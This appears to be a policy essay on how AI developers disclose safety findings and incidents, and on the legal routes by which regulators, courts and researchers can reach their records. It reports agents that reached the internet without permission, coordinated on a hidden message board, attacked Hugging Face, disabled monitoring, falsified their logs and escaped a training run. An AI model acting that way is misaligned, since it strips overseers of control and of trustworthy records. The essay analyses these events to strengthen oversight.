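Suppose a test costs a developer 0.05 on the same scale as the scores, and there is no duty to disclose. If the developer stays silent, outsiders will assume a score of 0.5 at best. If it runs the test, it has an even chance of scoring above 0.5, and scores in that range average 0.75. If it scores lower, it can stay silent and be treated as if it had not tested. Testing therefore gains it at least 0.125 on average, which is more than the test costs, so it tests. Outsiders can work this out, so they stop believing developers that claim not to have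 tested. Silence now suggests a bad result, and by the unravelling argument developers end up disclosing their results.

Now suppose the developer must disclose any result it has. If it tests, its published score will be 0.5 on average, which is what outsiders would assume without a test. Testing would cost it 0.05 and bring no gain on average, so it doesn't test. Outsiders believe it has no result, because hiding one would be illegal. Neither they nor the developer learns how dangerous the model is.

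The duty has this effect only under certain conditions:

- The developer is free to skip the test, and outsiders can't see whether it ran one.
- The state enforces the duty well enough for people to believe a developer that reports nothing.
- Without the duty, outsiders would have been suspicious of silence.
- The developer has little use for the result itself, and a good result helps it no more than a bad one hurts.

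The third condition is doubtful for AI because customers seldom punish silence about dangers to other people. But a duty to disclose can discourage testing even if that condition isn't met. A developer that tests for its own information will skip a test if it expects disclosure to harm it more than the knowledge would help. It may also have to add expensive safeguards or delay a release after a bad result, and Karnofsky described the pressure this put on Anthropic's judgements about its own models. If bad results would hurt a developer more than good ones would help, it may avoid even a free test.

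Steven Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) gives reasons to worry less about discouraging testing. Sellers who can hide bad results may test more than is good for society, because part of their gain is only a higher price at other sellers' expense. Under a duty to disclose, sellers still have good reason to run tests that show buyers how to get more from the product, because buyers will pay for that information. Shavell therefore favoured making sellers disclose. His reasoning is less reassuring for AI, because a test that protects strangers adds little to what customers will pay. A duty to disclose could discourage such tests without affecting those that help sales.

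The usual reply is to require a minimum amount of testing. Drug makers can't avoid bad news by skipping trials, because the FDA won't approve a medicine without them. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has an incentive to skip a risk assessment, or do it less rigorously, if the reporting duty applies only when it carries one out and the law doesn't say what an assessment must include. California's quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments are open to this objection.

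The existing rules set part of a minimum for testing. According to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, SB 53 requires large developers to assess every kind of danger named in its definition of catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar list, which includes harmful manipulation. But a list of dangers doesn't determine how thoroughly a developer must test for each one. A team that spends an afternoon trying to get around a model's safeguards has assessed the risk, but a team that spends three months on it is much more likely to find something it would have to disclose.

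Arnold and Llerena suggest two other remedies. The first is periodic reporting, which METR has argued would also give developers less reason to rush their assessments before a release. If a developer has to report every quarter whatever it finds, it can't avoid reporting by skipping a test. The second is to let companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that a company doesn't suffer for finding a problem first. The government would learn which failures are common but not whose models had them.

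American chemicals law offers some evidence for and against this effect. The Toxic Substances Control Act required companies to report substantial risks but didn't generally require them to test a new chemical before making it. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that, by EPA's estimate, only about 15% of the notices companies filed for new chemicals included any health or safety test data. That is what we would expect if a duty to disclose discouraged testing, but companies might have skipped the tests anyway because of their cost. But EPA's amnesty and its case against DuPont showed that some companies tested their chemicals and then hid the results.

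An amnesty can reveal only studies that exist, so it makes hiding studies look more common than not testing. Researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without a duty to disclose to find out how much testing the duty prevents.

Lawmakers can also let someone else run the test. Sellers of American homes built before 1978 must disclose any lead paint they know about but don't have to look for it, so they have a reason not to check. Federal law therefore gives buyers ten days to arrange their own inspection. Outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if the developer agrees.

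### Candid reports as evidence

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards were inadequate. Hoefer points out that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already relies partly on the number of incidents the state says the company described to investigators.

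Companies' responses to data breaches suggest that the risk of disclosure can discourage candid records. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in these responses, including lawyers, technical investigators and insurers. American courts generally protect confidential communications with a lawyer from disclosure if they were made for legal advice, so companies often have lawyers direct the investigation. The interviews suggested that some of these lawyers told investigators not to put their recommendations in writing, or to write no report at all, in case a court ordered the company to hand over what they wrote. That left the company's own security staff with less to learn from. The interviews can't be used to estimate how often this happens, but some of the people who described the practice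 had taken part in it.

An AI developer under the same advice could keep shorter logs or discuss worrying behaviour by phone. A record-keeping rule would limit this, just as a minimum-testing rule limits deliberate ignorance. The federal guidance of October 2026 recommends that developers preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter and write a report after each incident, but compliance is voluntary.

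### How aviation protects people who report

Aviation instead makes candid reporting safer for the person who does it. In the United States, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report mistakes to a system run by NASA, which cannot punish them. *AI incident reporting a regulatory review* describes the system as confidential, voluntary and non-punitive. NASA removes identifying details before sharing a report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish people, may not use the reports against those who filed them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA hasn't found another violation in the previous five years.

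European aviation law protects people who must report incidents. Regulation 376/2014, which combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, requires authorities to remove identifying details. It also follows a principle called "just culture", under which people don't face punishment for honest mistakes but do for gross negligence or deliberate violations. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents that involve AI agents, cites the regulation and suggests a similar approach for the AI Act's reporting duties.

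Removing names would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. There are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a reader who knows the industry could often guess which company a report describes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing written accounts with categories broad enough that each contains several reports. That would help with privacy but remove the details that make a report useful to engineers.

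American law also limits what lawyers can use in court after a crash. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, investigates accidents and publishes a report with its conclusions about the cause, but neither side may use that report in a lawsuit for damages. Both sides can use the investigators' factual reports, and a judge can order the release of a cockpit voice recording if a fair trial requires it. Families can still sue the airline or the manufacturer, but they have to prove the cause themselves.

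According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis argues that the EU should adopt both parts of this arrangement for AI by separating reporting from liability and setting up independent investigators. The first part requires the second, because if a developer's report can't be used against it, someone else has to establish what happened.

### Proposals for AI

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* proposes broader reporting duties and tries to make reporting less risky for developers. According to Hoefer's summary, it recommends that reporting regimes cover near-misses and find ways to encourage candid, early reports. It also criticises European rules for not requiring independent investigation, which suggests that it doesn't treat candour as enough. Near-miss reports would depend most on encouragement, because outsiders seldom learn of an event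 that harmed nobody unless the developer reports it.

Other proposals are more specific about the reward. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that companies that voluntarily report near-misses should receive protection from liability, or credit from regulators for good faith. In a paper presented in IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Noam Kolt and colleagues propose legal safe harbours for developers that report. At an international meeting in October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, cited aviation's near-miss reports when he proposed a small pilot scheme for countries to share information about AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, he wanted it to include failures seen by governments and businesses that use the models, because nearly all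 safety information now comes from developers.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, disagrees about making near-miss reports compulsory. It argues that voluntary channels are generally better for minor incidents and early warnings, and that a very broad duty could discourage companies from sharing them. The argument has some merit, since engineers who have to consult a lawyer about every odd result will share fewer of them. But the Forum's members are the companies that the duty would bind. They already have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how they use it unclear. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the voluntary channel works. European aviation has both compulsory and voluntary reporting.

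### What the protection costs the victims

The strongest reason to be wary of these proposals is that they could protect a developer from the people it has harmed. How serious this is depends on what the law protects:

- **Keeping reports confidential** makes it harder for victims to learn whom to sue.
- **Barring a report from court** leaves victims free to use other evidence, such as logs and witnesses, if they can get it.
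- **Reducing fines** costs victims little directly, although a smaller fine gives the developer less reason to prevent the next incident.
- **Removing liability** leaves victims to pay for harm that the developer caused.

Only the last of these takes away the victim's claim, and American aviation law doesn't give airlines that protection. On international flights, a treaty requires airlines to pay proven damages of up to roughly $200,000 for a passenger's death or injury without proof that the airline was at fault, so the passenger's family doesn't need an admission of fault to recover that money. Someone harmed by an AI agent would often have to prove that the developer was careless, and the best evidence of that is what the developer's staff knew and when.

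The DuPont case shows why a ban should cover only the report itself. The residents' lawyer built his case on the company's internal documents. If the law had also protected the tests and memos behind a report, DuPont could have filed one and kept most of that evidence from him. The ban's terms would also have to be clear, to avoid another dispute like the one over EPA's amnesty.

The case for protection is stronger for near-misses, because there is no victim yet when the report is made. But a later victim may want to use the report. In May 2026, OpenAI saw its agents reaching the internet without permission, about six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had sent the state a protected report about this, Hugging Face couldn't have used it to show that OpenAI had been warned. Hugging Face could still have demanded the May logs in a lawsuit, if OpenAI had kept them and Hugging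 Face knew to ask.

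## What can outsiders see when the developer does not volunteer it?

Outsiders can sometimes see a great deal, but usually months after the event and only because they already knew something had happened. Regulators, prosecutors and legislative committees can demand records, and people who sue a developer can get them through a court. Employees can report what they know, and a developer can invite investigators in. Most of these people are not allowed to publish everything they see.

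### The European Commission

The European Commission can ask for records before anything has gone wrong. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce Article 91 of the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand the technical documentation that the Act requires them to keep, and any other information it needs to check whether they are complying. For models with systemic risk, the documentation must describe the developer's evaluations and their results in detail. The Commission must state the purpose of its request, specify what it wants and set a deadline.

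Others can prompt the Commission to act. A panel of independent scientists can alert it if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. A company that builds products on a model can complain that the model's developer has broken the rules.

The developer still searches its own files for the answer, as DuPont did when EPA asked for its toxicological information in 1997. An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to the same fines as other breaches of the Act, but the Commission would need some other source to discover an omission.

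Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office test a model itself to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the developer's information isn't enough. The office can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. Experts who run their own test of whether a model helps with biological weapons don't have to rely on the developer's choice of results. But they also need the logs, because testing a model won't show what the developer knew at an earlier date or what its agents did then.

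The Act generally excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. A model that OpenAI used only internally was responsible for most of the Hugging Face break-in, so the company could argue that the Commission had no right to examine that model. The argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, which was already public. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act.

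The public may never hear about a request. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and the Act doesn't require the Commission to announce what it has asked for. The Commission can also hold an informal "structured dialogue" with the developer before making a binding request.

### State attorneys general

US state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, began demanding answers within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. In early August, 15 of them wrote to the company, telling it to keep everything "relating in any way to" the intrusion, including its agents' use of other accounts and services (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). The letter didn't obtain any records, but a company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks penalties in a later lawsuit.

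The attorneys general knew what to ask about because Hugging Face, the victim, had published its own findings. Their letter, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), cited press reports and Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 actions by OpenAI's agents.

Alabama went further on 24 August and announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) described the subject as OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", which seems to assume the investigation's outcome.

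California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of the month. Bonta called it part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models, so it wasn't limited to Hugging Face. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, connects the subpoena with reports of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers at about the same time.

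California's attorney general can issue an investigative subpoena without a judge's permission but has to go to court to enforce it. State law generally forbids officials from revealing what they learn from private records obtained this way, except in settings such as a court case. The public therefore learns little from an investigation unless it leads to a lawsuit.

State attorneys general can subpoena a developer without waiting for an incident. A coalition of 42 of them subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June, more than a month before the Hugging Face announcement. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) lists the subjects that the Wall Street Journal saw in the document, including advertising, health data, children, company policies and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

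About two weeks before that subpoena arrived, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. None of the subjects listed in the subpoena clearly covers this. The states asked about dangers they were already worried about, and they had no reason to suspect this one.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, on 16 November. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state's count of more than 80 loss-of-control incidents comes from OpenAI's admission to Bonta's office. In a statement quoted by CBS News, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

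IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that nobody has independently confirmed the figure of 80 cyberattacks. The count also depends on how OpenAI defines losing control. A developer with a stricter definition might have reported 20 cases from the same logs.

California alleges that OpenAI published only 27 of the incidents. If so, the state knows that more than 50 others exist but may know little else about them. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI hadn't answered its detailed questions, and that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

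The state also complains that its subpoenas yielded a "smattering" of public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with people outside the company. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) relays this passage from the news site CyberScoop, which quoted the complaint.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He also pointed to the technical report, the independent report and the notices OpenAI had sent to affected organisations.

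No court has tested either account. Bonta sued about 47 days after serving the investigative subpoena, and large companies often hand over documents in stages over a longer period. But OpenAI had already completed a long internal investigation, so it could have described many of the incidents fairly quickly.

Much of the complaint relies on material that OpenAI volunteered. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that Bonta cited OpenAI's early October report that agents inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. The complaint also describes an agent's escape during a training run on 20 September. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

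A lawsuit gives the state stronger tools than it had during the investigation. The state can use discovery to demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and it can ask a judge to overrule OpenAI's objections. The public can normally read what the parties file in court, though not everything they exchange. If the case settles early, most of the evidence may never be presented in court.

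The penalties Bonta wants are small by comparison. He is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so 80 violations would cost the two named defendants $400,000 together. A court could count many more violations, for example by treating misleading statements to different people separately. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it operates.

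### Private lawsuits

Private plaintiffs can also use legal discovery. In an American federal court, a party can demand evidence relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, unless a privilege protects it. But the plaintiff first needs a legal claim of its own, and defendants usually try to have the case dismissed before much discovery takes place.

Lawsuits have already revealed a lot of information about AI developers, though mostly about copyright and company politics. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case, judges ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Authors who sued Anthropic established that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. In Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified about a 52-page memo in which he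 had accused Sam Altman, the chief executive, of a pattern of lying.

Evidence from one case can help people who aren't parties to it. During the spring 2026 trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 organisations, told California Attorney General Rob Bonta that new evidence about the company's governance was emerging. It urged him to reconsider the agreement that had let OpenAI restructure as a for-profit business. The coalition opposed that restructuring, so its reading of the evidence isn't neutral, but it could make the argument because the trial was public.

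These plaintiffs sued over their own losses, not to learn how dangerous a model was, and discovery is limited to what is relevant to their claims. Suits over physical harm are more closely related to safety findings. One woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a user who was threatening to kill her, and that OpenAI has an internal flag for "Mass Casualty Weapons" that appears in none of its system cards or safety documents. But people can't sue now over an injury that a model might cause them next year.

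Even if a demand succeeds, the public may learn nothing. Judges can issue a protective order, which limits who may see the evidence and what they may do with it. In large cases, the parties usually agree on a general order that lets each side mark its own documents as confidential. The most sensitive documents go only to the other side's lawyers and approved experts, who could therefore learn of a serious danger and be unable to warn the people at risk. They may also have to return or destroy the documents when the case ends.

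The order protects real secrets too, such as source code and users' private conversations, and a company would fight discovery much harder without it. The other side can challenge a confidential marking. Judges demand stronger reasons for keeping a document secret once a party relies on it in court. In a copyright case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected a broad request for secrecy in January 2025 because he thought it was "designed to avoid negative publicity".

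When Robert Bilott sent EPA DuPont's documents on PFOA, the company asked a federal court to stop him from giving the government what he had found. The court refused. If it had agreed, EPA might have waited much longer to learn about the workers' blood tests.

Developers can use legal discovery against their critics. In autumn 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, in its litigation with Musk. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* that the company wanted to know which former employees his group had spoken to and what the group had told them. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas.

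OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind some of its critics, and its strategy chief said the timing of the Midas Project's creation raised questions about transparency. Johnston denied ever taking money from Musk or speaking with him, and said insurers had refused to cover his group after news of the subpoena. Whatever OpenAI intended, a former employee who reads about such a subpoena has a reason not to talk to a watchdog.

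### Congress

Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records after the Hugging Face attack, "to little avail", as Mission Local put it in September. A company must answer a valid subpoena from a congressional committee, but not a letter from a member. The majority party normally decides whether to issue a subpoena.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their margins at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas they would issue. Democrats have indicated that they plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, among many other subjects.

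A congressional committee can investigate an entire industry without proving that anyone has broken the law, as long as the inquiry could inform legislation. It can also publish what it finds, unlike a plaintiff bound by a protective order. In April 1998, the House Commerce Committee posted online about 39,000 tobacco industry documents it had obtained by subpoena.

Enforcing a congressional subpoena is slow. If a company defies one, Congress can refer it to the Justice Department for prosecution, but the department answers to President Trump, who has vowed not to "stifle" AI. Congress can also ask a court to order the company to comply, and the company can appeal. The two sides usually negotiate, so the company has some influence over what it hands over.

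Congress will also have to decide who does the work. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. A new bipartisan caucus of more than two dozen House members plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen. It can ask contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies for help, but a caucus cannot issue subpoenas.

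### Public records and public traces

Public records laws apply to government agencies, so a citizen can't use them to demand documents directly from a private developer. A federal agency held the contracts that Hughes Bagley's prosecutor had overlooked, so Bagley was able to get them, and Turner's team got the missing antidepressant results from the FDA. For outsiders to get an AI developer's finding this way, the developer must first have given it to an agency, and the agency must be free to release it.

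In California, outsiders mostly cannot use public records requests to see developers' safety reports. SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from the state's public records law: reports of critical safety incidents, developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports from employees whom the Act protects. The legislature explained that these documents might contain information that could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident.

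That is a good reason to withhold the details of a weak safeguard, but a poor one to withhold the date of an incident that ended a year ago. The Act requires developers to justify redactions in the documents they publish, but its exemption for incident reports covers the whole report, so the public can't request a redacted copy.

Federal law has a general exemption from disclosure for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. It would probably cover most of what developers voluntarily send to the government's AI centres, at least if they normally keep that information private.

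Records laws may be more useful when an AI agent has affected a public body. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Those agencies may have server logs and emails about what happened. Anyone can request them, but the agencies could withhold some for security reasons, and requests can take months.

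Some of OpenAI's agents left traces that anyone could read. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers followed these traces without access to the company's records. The agents made close to 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, leaving links to help one another with tasks. They also exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, including some about a task involving cancer statistics in Iowa.

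Vanderbilt University's public web statistics showed that agents had requested the address of one campus news page tens of thousands of times. The requests put the agents' queries for FBI crime data, and one user's access key, into a log that anyone could see.

The researchers did this impressive work in less than two months from OpenAI's first announcement. Such work can reveal only what agents did on systems that outsiders can observe. For example, outsiders would find no trace on a chemistry wiki of an agent disabling its developer's own monitoring. NPR reports that the 80 losses of control in California's complaint are more than outside researchers had found on their own.

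### Employees

Employees can report dangers that nobody outside the company suspects. SB 53 bars developers from punishing some of them, called "covered employees", for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information shows such a danger or violation, but doesn't have to be right.

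The protection is fairly strong for the people it covers. An employee who sues has to show that reporting the danger probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee monthly and report the concerns to their officers and directors at least quarterly, except any the employee has accused.

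However, SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it doesn't protect them for telling a journalist. A software engineer on another team who sees an alarming log may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations.

The definition of catastrophic risk also makes reporting harder. A covered employee who wanted to report the agents that reached the internet in May would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the episode revealed a danger meeting that definition, or that OpenAI had broken the Act. Many people would hesitate to risk their career on that judgement, even if a court would later have agreed with them.

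European law gives whistleblowers broader protection. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors as well as employees, and it can protect people who go public if the authorities fail to act on a report or the danger is imminent. It is less clear how much the directive would help an engineer in San Francisco.

Contracts can also discourage people from speaking up. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice and released former employees from those terms. California now alleges that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, but no court has yet considered the allegation.

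### METR and Redwood's investigation

Because OpenAI agreed to give them access, METR and Redwood Research could study agents' logs that the public had not seen. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board, about 700 had joined the attack, and some had falsified parts of their activity logs.

The falsified logs are relevant to whether California's law covered the attack. The falsification would have been hard to discover from emails and presentations, because finding it required comparing what the agents did with what they recorded.

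Mission Local reports that the investigation covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents using an improvised message board a month before that period began. The period ended six days before OpenAI detected the attack, so the investigation did not cover any of the company's response.

OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 5 July fell within the 18 days. But the investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, security failures or response, so they could do little to examine whether the staff on call should have stopped the test. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the researchers had done a good job but said their report barely addressed OpenAI's organisational failures.

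It can be reasonable to limit an investigation. The investigators were at OpenAI for six days, and in so short a time a narrow question can get a better answer than a broad one. But these limits excluded the questions most likely to embarrass the company or help someone sue it, so the report is good evidence about what the agents did but weak evidence about whether OpenAI behaved responsibly.

### Speed, breadth and knowing what to ask for

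The days in this table run from 21 July, when OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack.

| Route | Speed | What it can reach | Must an outsider already suspect something? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can ask at any time | Documentation, other information needed to check compliance, and the model | No, but a general request leaves more to the developer |
| State subpoenas | 34 days to Alabama's, about 71 to California's | Records relevant to the investigation | Usually |
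| California's lawsuit | 118 days to filing, with discovery still to come | Documents and testimony relevant to the claims | Yes |
| Private lawsuits | Often years | The same | Yes, and the plaintiff needs a claim |
| Congress | New majority from January 2027 | Almost anything relevant to legislation | Usually |
| Public records laws | Weeks to years | What an agency holds and may release | Usually |
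| Public traces | About 50 days | What agents do on systems outsiders can observe | Usually |
| Employees | Potentially the same day | What one person has seen | No |
| Access by agreement | 36 days to a published report | What the developer allows | The developer decides |

The access OpenAI gave voluntarily led to a detailed public analysis in little more than a month. California says its subpoenas had produced very little by the time the state sued. A developer has more reason to cooperate with investigators who have agreed not to judge its conduct than with a prosecutor who wants to prove that it broke the law. The prosecutor may eventually learn more, because OpenAI can't exclude its handling of the May warning from a lawsuit about its safeguards.

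For outsiders, knowing what to ask for matters more than speed. When OpenAI's team saw agents reaching the internet in late May 2026, the Commission couldn't yet enforce its powers, and the attorneys general were preparing questions about other subjects. Hugging Face had nothing to sue over. The teacher's chemistry wiki may already have contained some of the agents' edits, but nobody had a reason to connect them with OpenAI. Only OpenAI or one of its employees could have told the attorney general that week.

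## What checks would reveal what a developer left out?

Lawmakers can keep requiring developers to volunteer their safety findings and add a way to test whether they do. Each check in this table misses some kinds of omission, and the developer often pays the person or firm doing the checking.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of withheld items | A known finding that the developer decided not to report | A finding that isn't on the list, or has a vague entry | The developer |
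| Duty to preserve records | Later deletion or alteration | Anything nobody recorded | The developer |
| Neutral reviewer | An unjustified redaction or refusal | An item nobody knows to dispute | Usually the government |
| Independent audit | Broken commitments, misleading summaries, and unreported findings in the auditor's sample | Anything outside the audit's scope or sample | Usually the developer |
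| Embedded evaluators | Problems that staff know about but haven't reported | Whatever the team has no time or permission to read | The developer, or the evaluators' own funders |

### Listing what the developer withheld

California and Illinois require developers to describe their redactions, but a test that a published document never mentioned leaves nothing to describe.

A fuller list would work like England's schedule of unused material. It would list every test, with the date, the model version, the danger tested, whether the safeguards were on, and where the developer reported the result. If a developer had run 40 tests and published one result, readers would know about the other 39 and could ask about them.

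The developer's software should add each test to a list when the test starts, before anyone knows the result, much as medical researchers register a trial. A list of only tests would not have included OpenAI's warning in May 2026, because staff noticed the agents' behaviour when they were not testing for it. The list would also need to include alerts and internal incident reports.

Even a bare list can give away trade secrets, for example by revealing that a company has an unreleased model. The best solution is to give the regulator the full list and the public a shorter one. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, takes this approach to redactions. A developer that blacked out part of a published document would have to send the Department of Commerce a complete copy.

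### Can the government make a developer speak?

American developers could challenge some of these duties under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court reasoned that these requirements forced companies to express views on controversial subjects. California agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce them.

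Keeping a report confidential may not solve the problem. A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court had blocked a requirement that online services assess the risk of children seeing harmful content. It did so even though companies had to give those assessments to the state only on request.

The best reply is that a state can require safety reports to contain facts about a product instead of opinions. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), the same appeals court upheld an Oregon law that requires drug makers to report information about their prices, including the reasons for large increases. None of these cases was about AI safety, but they suggest that a reporting requirement is more likely to survive a legal challenge if the state asks which tests a developer ran and what happened than if it asks whether the developer's model poses a catastrophic risk.

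### Asking fixed questions

Factual questions also leave the developer less room to decide what matters. SB 53 doesn't specify what developers' summaries of risk from internal use must contain. Charnock and colleagues propose a set of questions about models that developers use inside the company, and they would give priority to these four:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
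- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards do the internal models have?
- What proportion of changes to the process for training frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the hardest to evade because the answer must be a number. Similar questions in the full set cover the average share of the company's internal computing that went to these models over the previous month, and whether the models usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. A developer has much more discretion in answering the question about worrying behaviours, and could describe its monitoring in detail without revealing what the monitors had found. It might be better to ask how many times in the past 90 days an agent had reached a network or account it wasn't authorised to use, a count in which OpenAI would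 have had to include the May episode.

Some answers could help competitors or attackers. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing computing figures only in a general form, and telling regulators about related models before telling the public. They say developers can usually describe methods for training a model to behave well without creating a security risk, but that details of monitoring systems could show an attacker how to avoid them. Those details could go to regulators or trusted evaluators through secure channels.

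Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify developers' answers. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because their reports form a written record that could later be used against them. DuPont's incomplete answer to EPA in 1997 is a reason to doubt this, since years passed before it caused the company any trouble.

More questions and longer lists could also flood an agency with trivial material. But there are only a few frontier developers, and an agency with enough staff can compare standard answers by computer and read a sample of the rest. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (usually called SB 315) charges large developers for the cost of administering it, which helps pay for that staff.

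### Preserving records and settling disputes

A check can reveal an omission only if the evidence still exists. SB 315 requires developers to keep redacted information for five years, and to keep each audit report for as long as they offer a frontier model and five years afterward. It doesn't say how long they must keep agent logs or unpublished test results. A developer could decide that an odd episode wasn't reportable and delete the log before an auditor arrived.

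Regulators could make it possible to detect altered or deleted logs without holding the logs. A standard computing technique turns any file into a short code, or fingerprint, that changes if anyone alters the file but can't be used to reconstruct its contents. If a developer sent the regulator a fingerprint of its records every week, an auditor could later check that nobody had changed or removed anything. The fingerprint wouldn't show whether the records were accurate to begin with. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their own activity logs, so developers also need to record what agents do somewhere the agents can't write.

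When a developer admits to withholding something, a neutral reviewer can decide whether that was justified. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge redactions in certain outside safety assessments. An under secretary at the Department of Commerce would then have 30 days to review the redaction and could read the unredacted report in private. Journalists and researchers couldn't bring a challenge. The review would also cover only redactions in existing reports, so it wouldn't uncover an incident the developer had never reported.

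### Independent audits

An auditor can look for omissions that nobody has complained about. When Illinois passed SB 315, it was the only one of three states with frontier AI laws to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year and provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

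The audit covers the section of the law on safety frameworks, transparency reports, risks from internal use and misleading statements. An auditor could therefore discover that a system card misleadingly left out a test, or that the developer hadn't followed its own framework. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, but the auditor might still check compliance with it indirectly, because the framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents.

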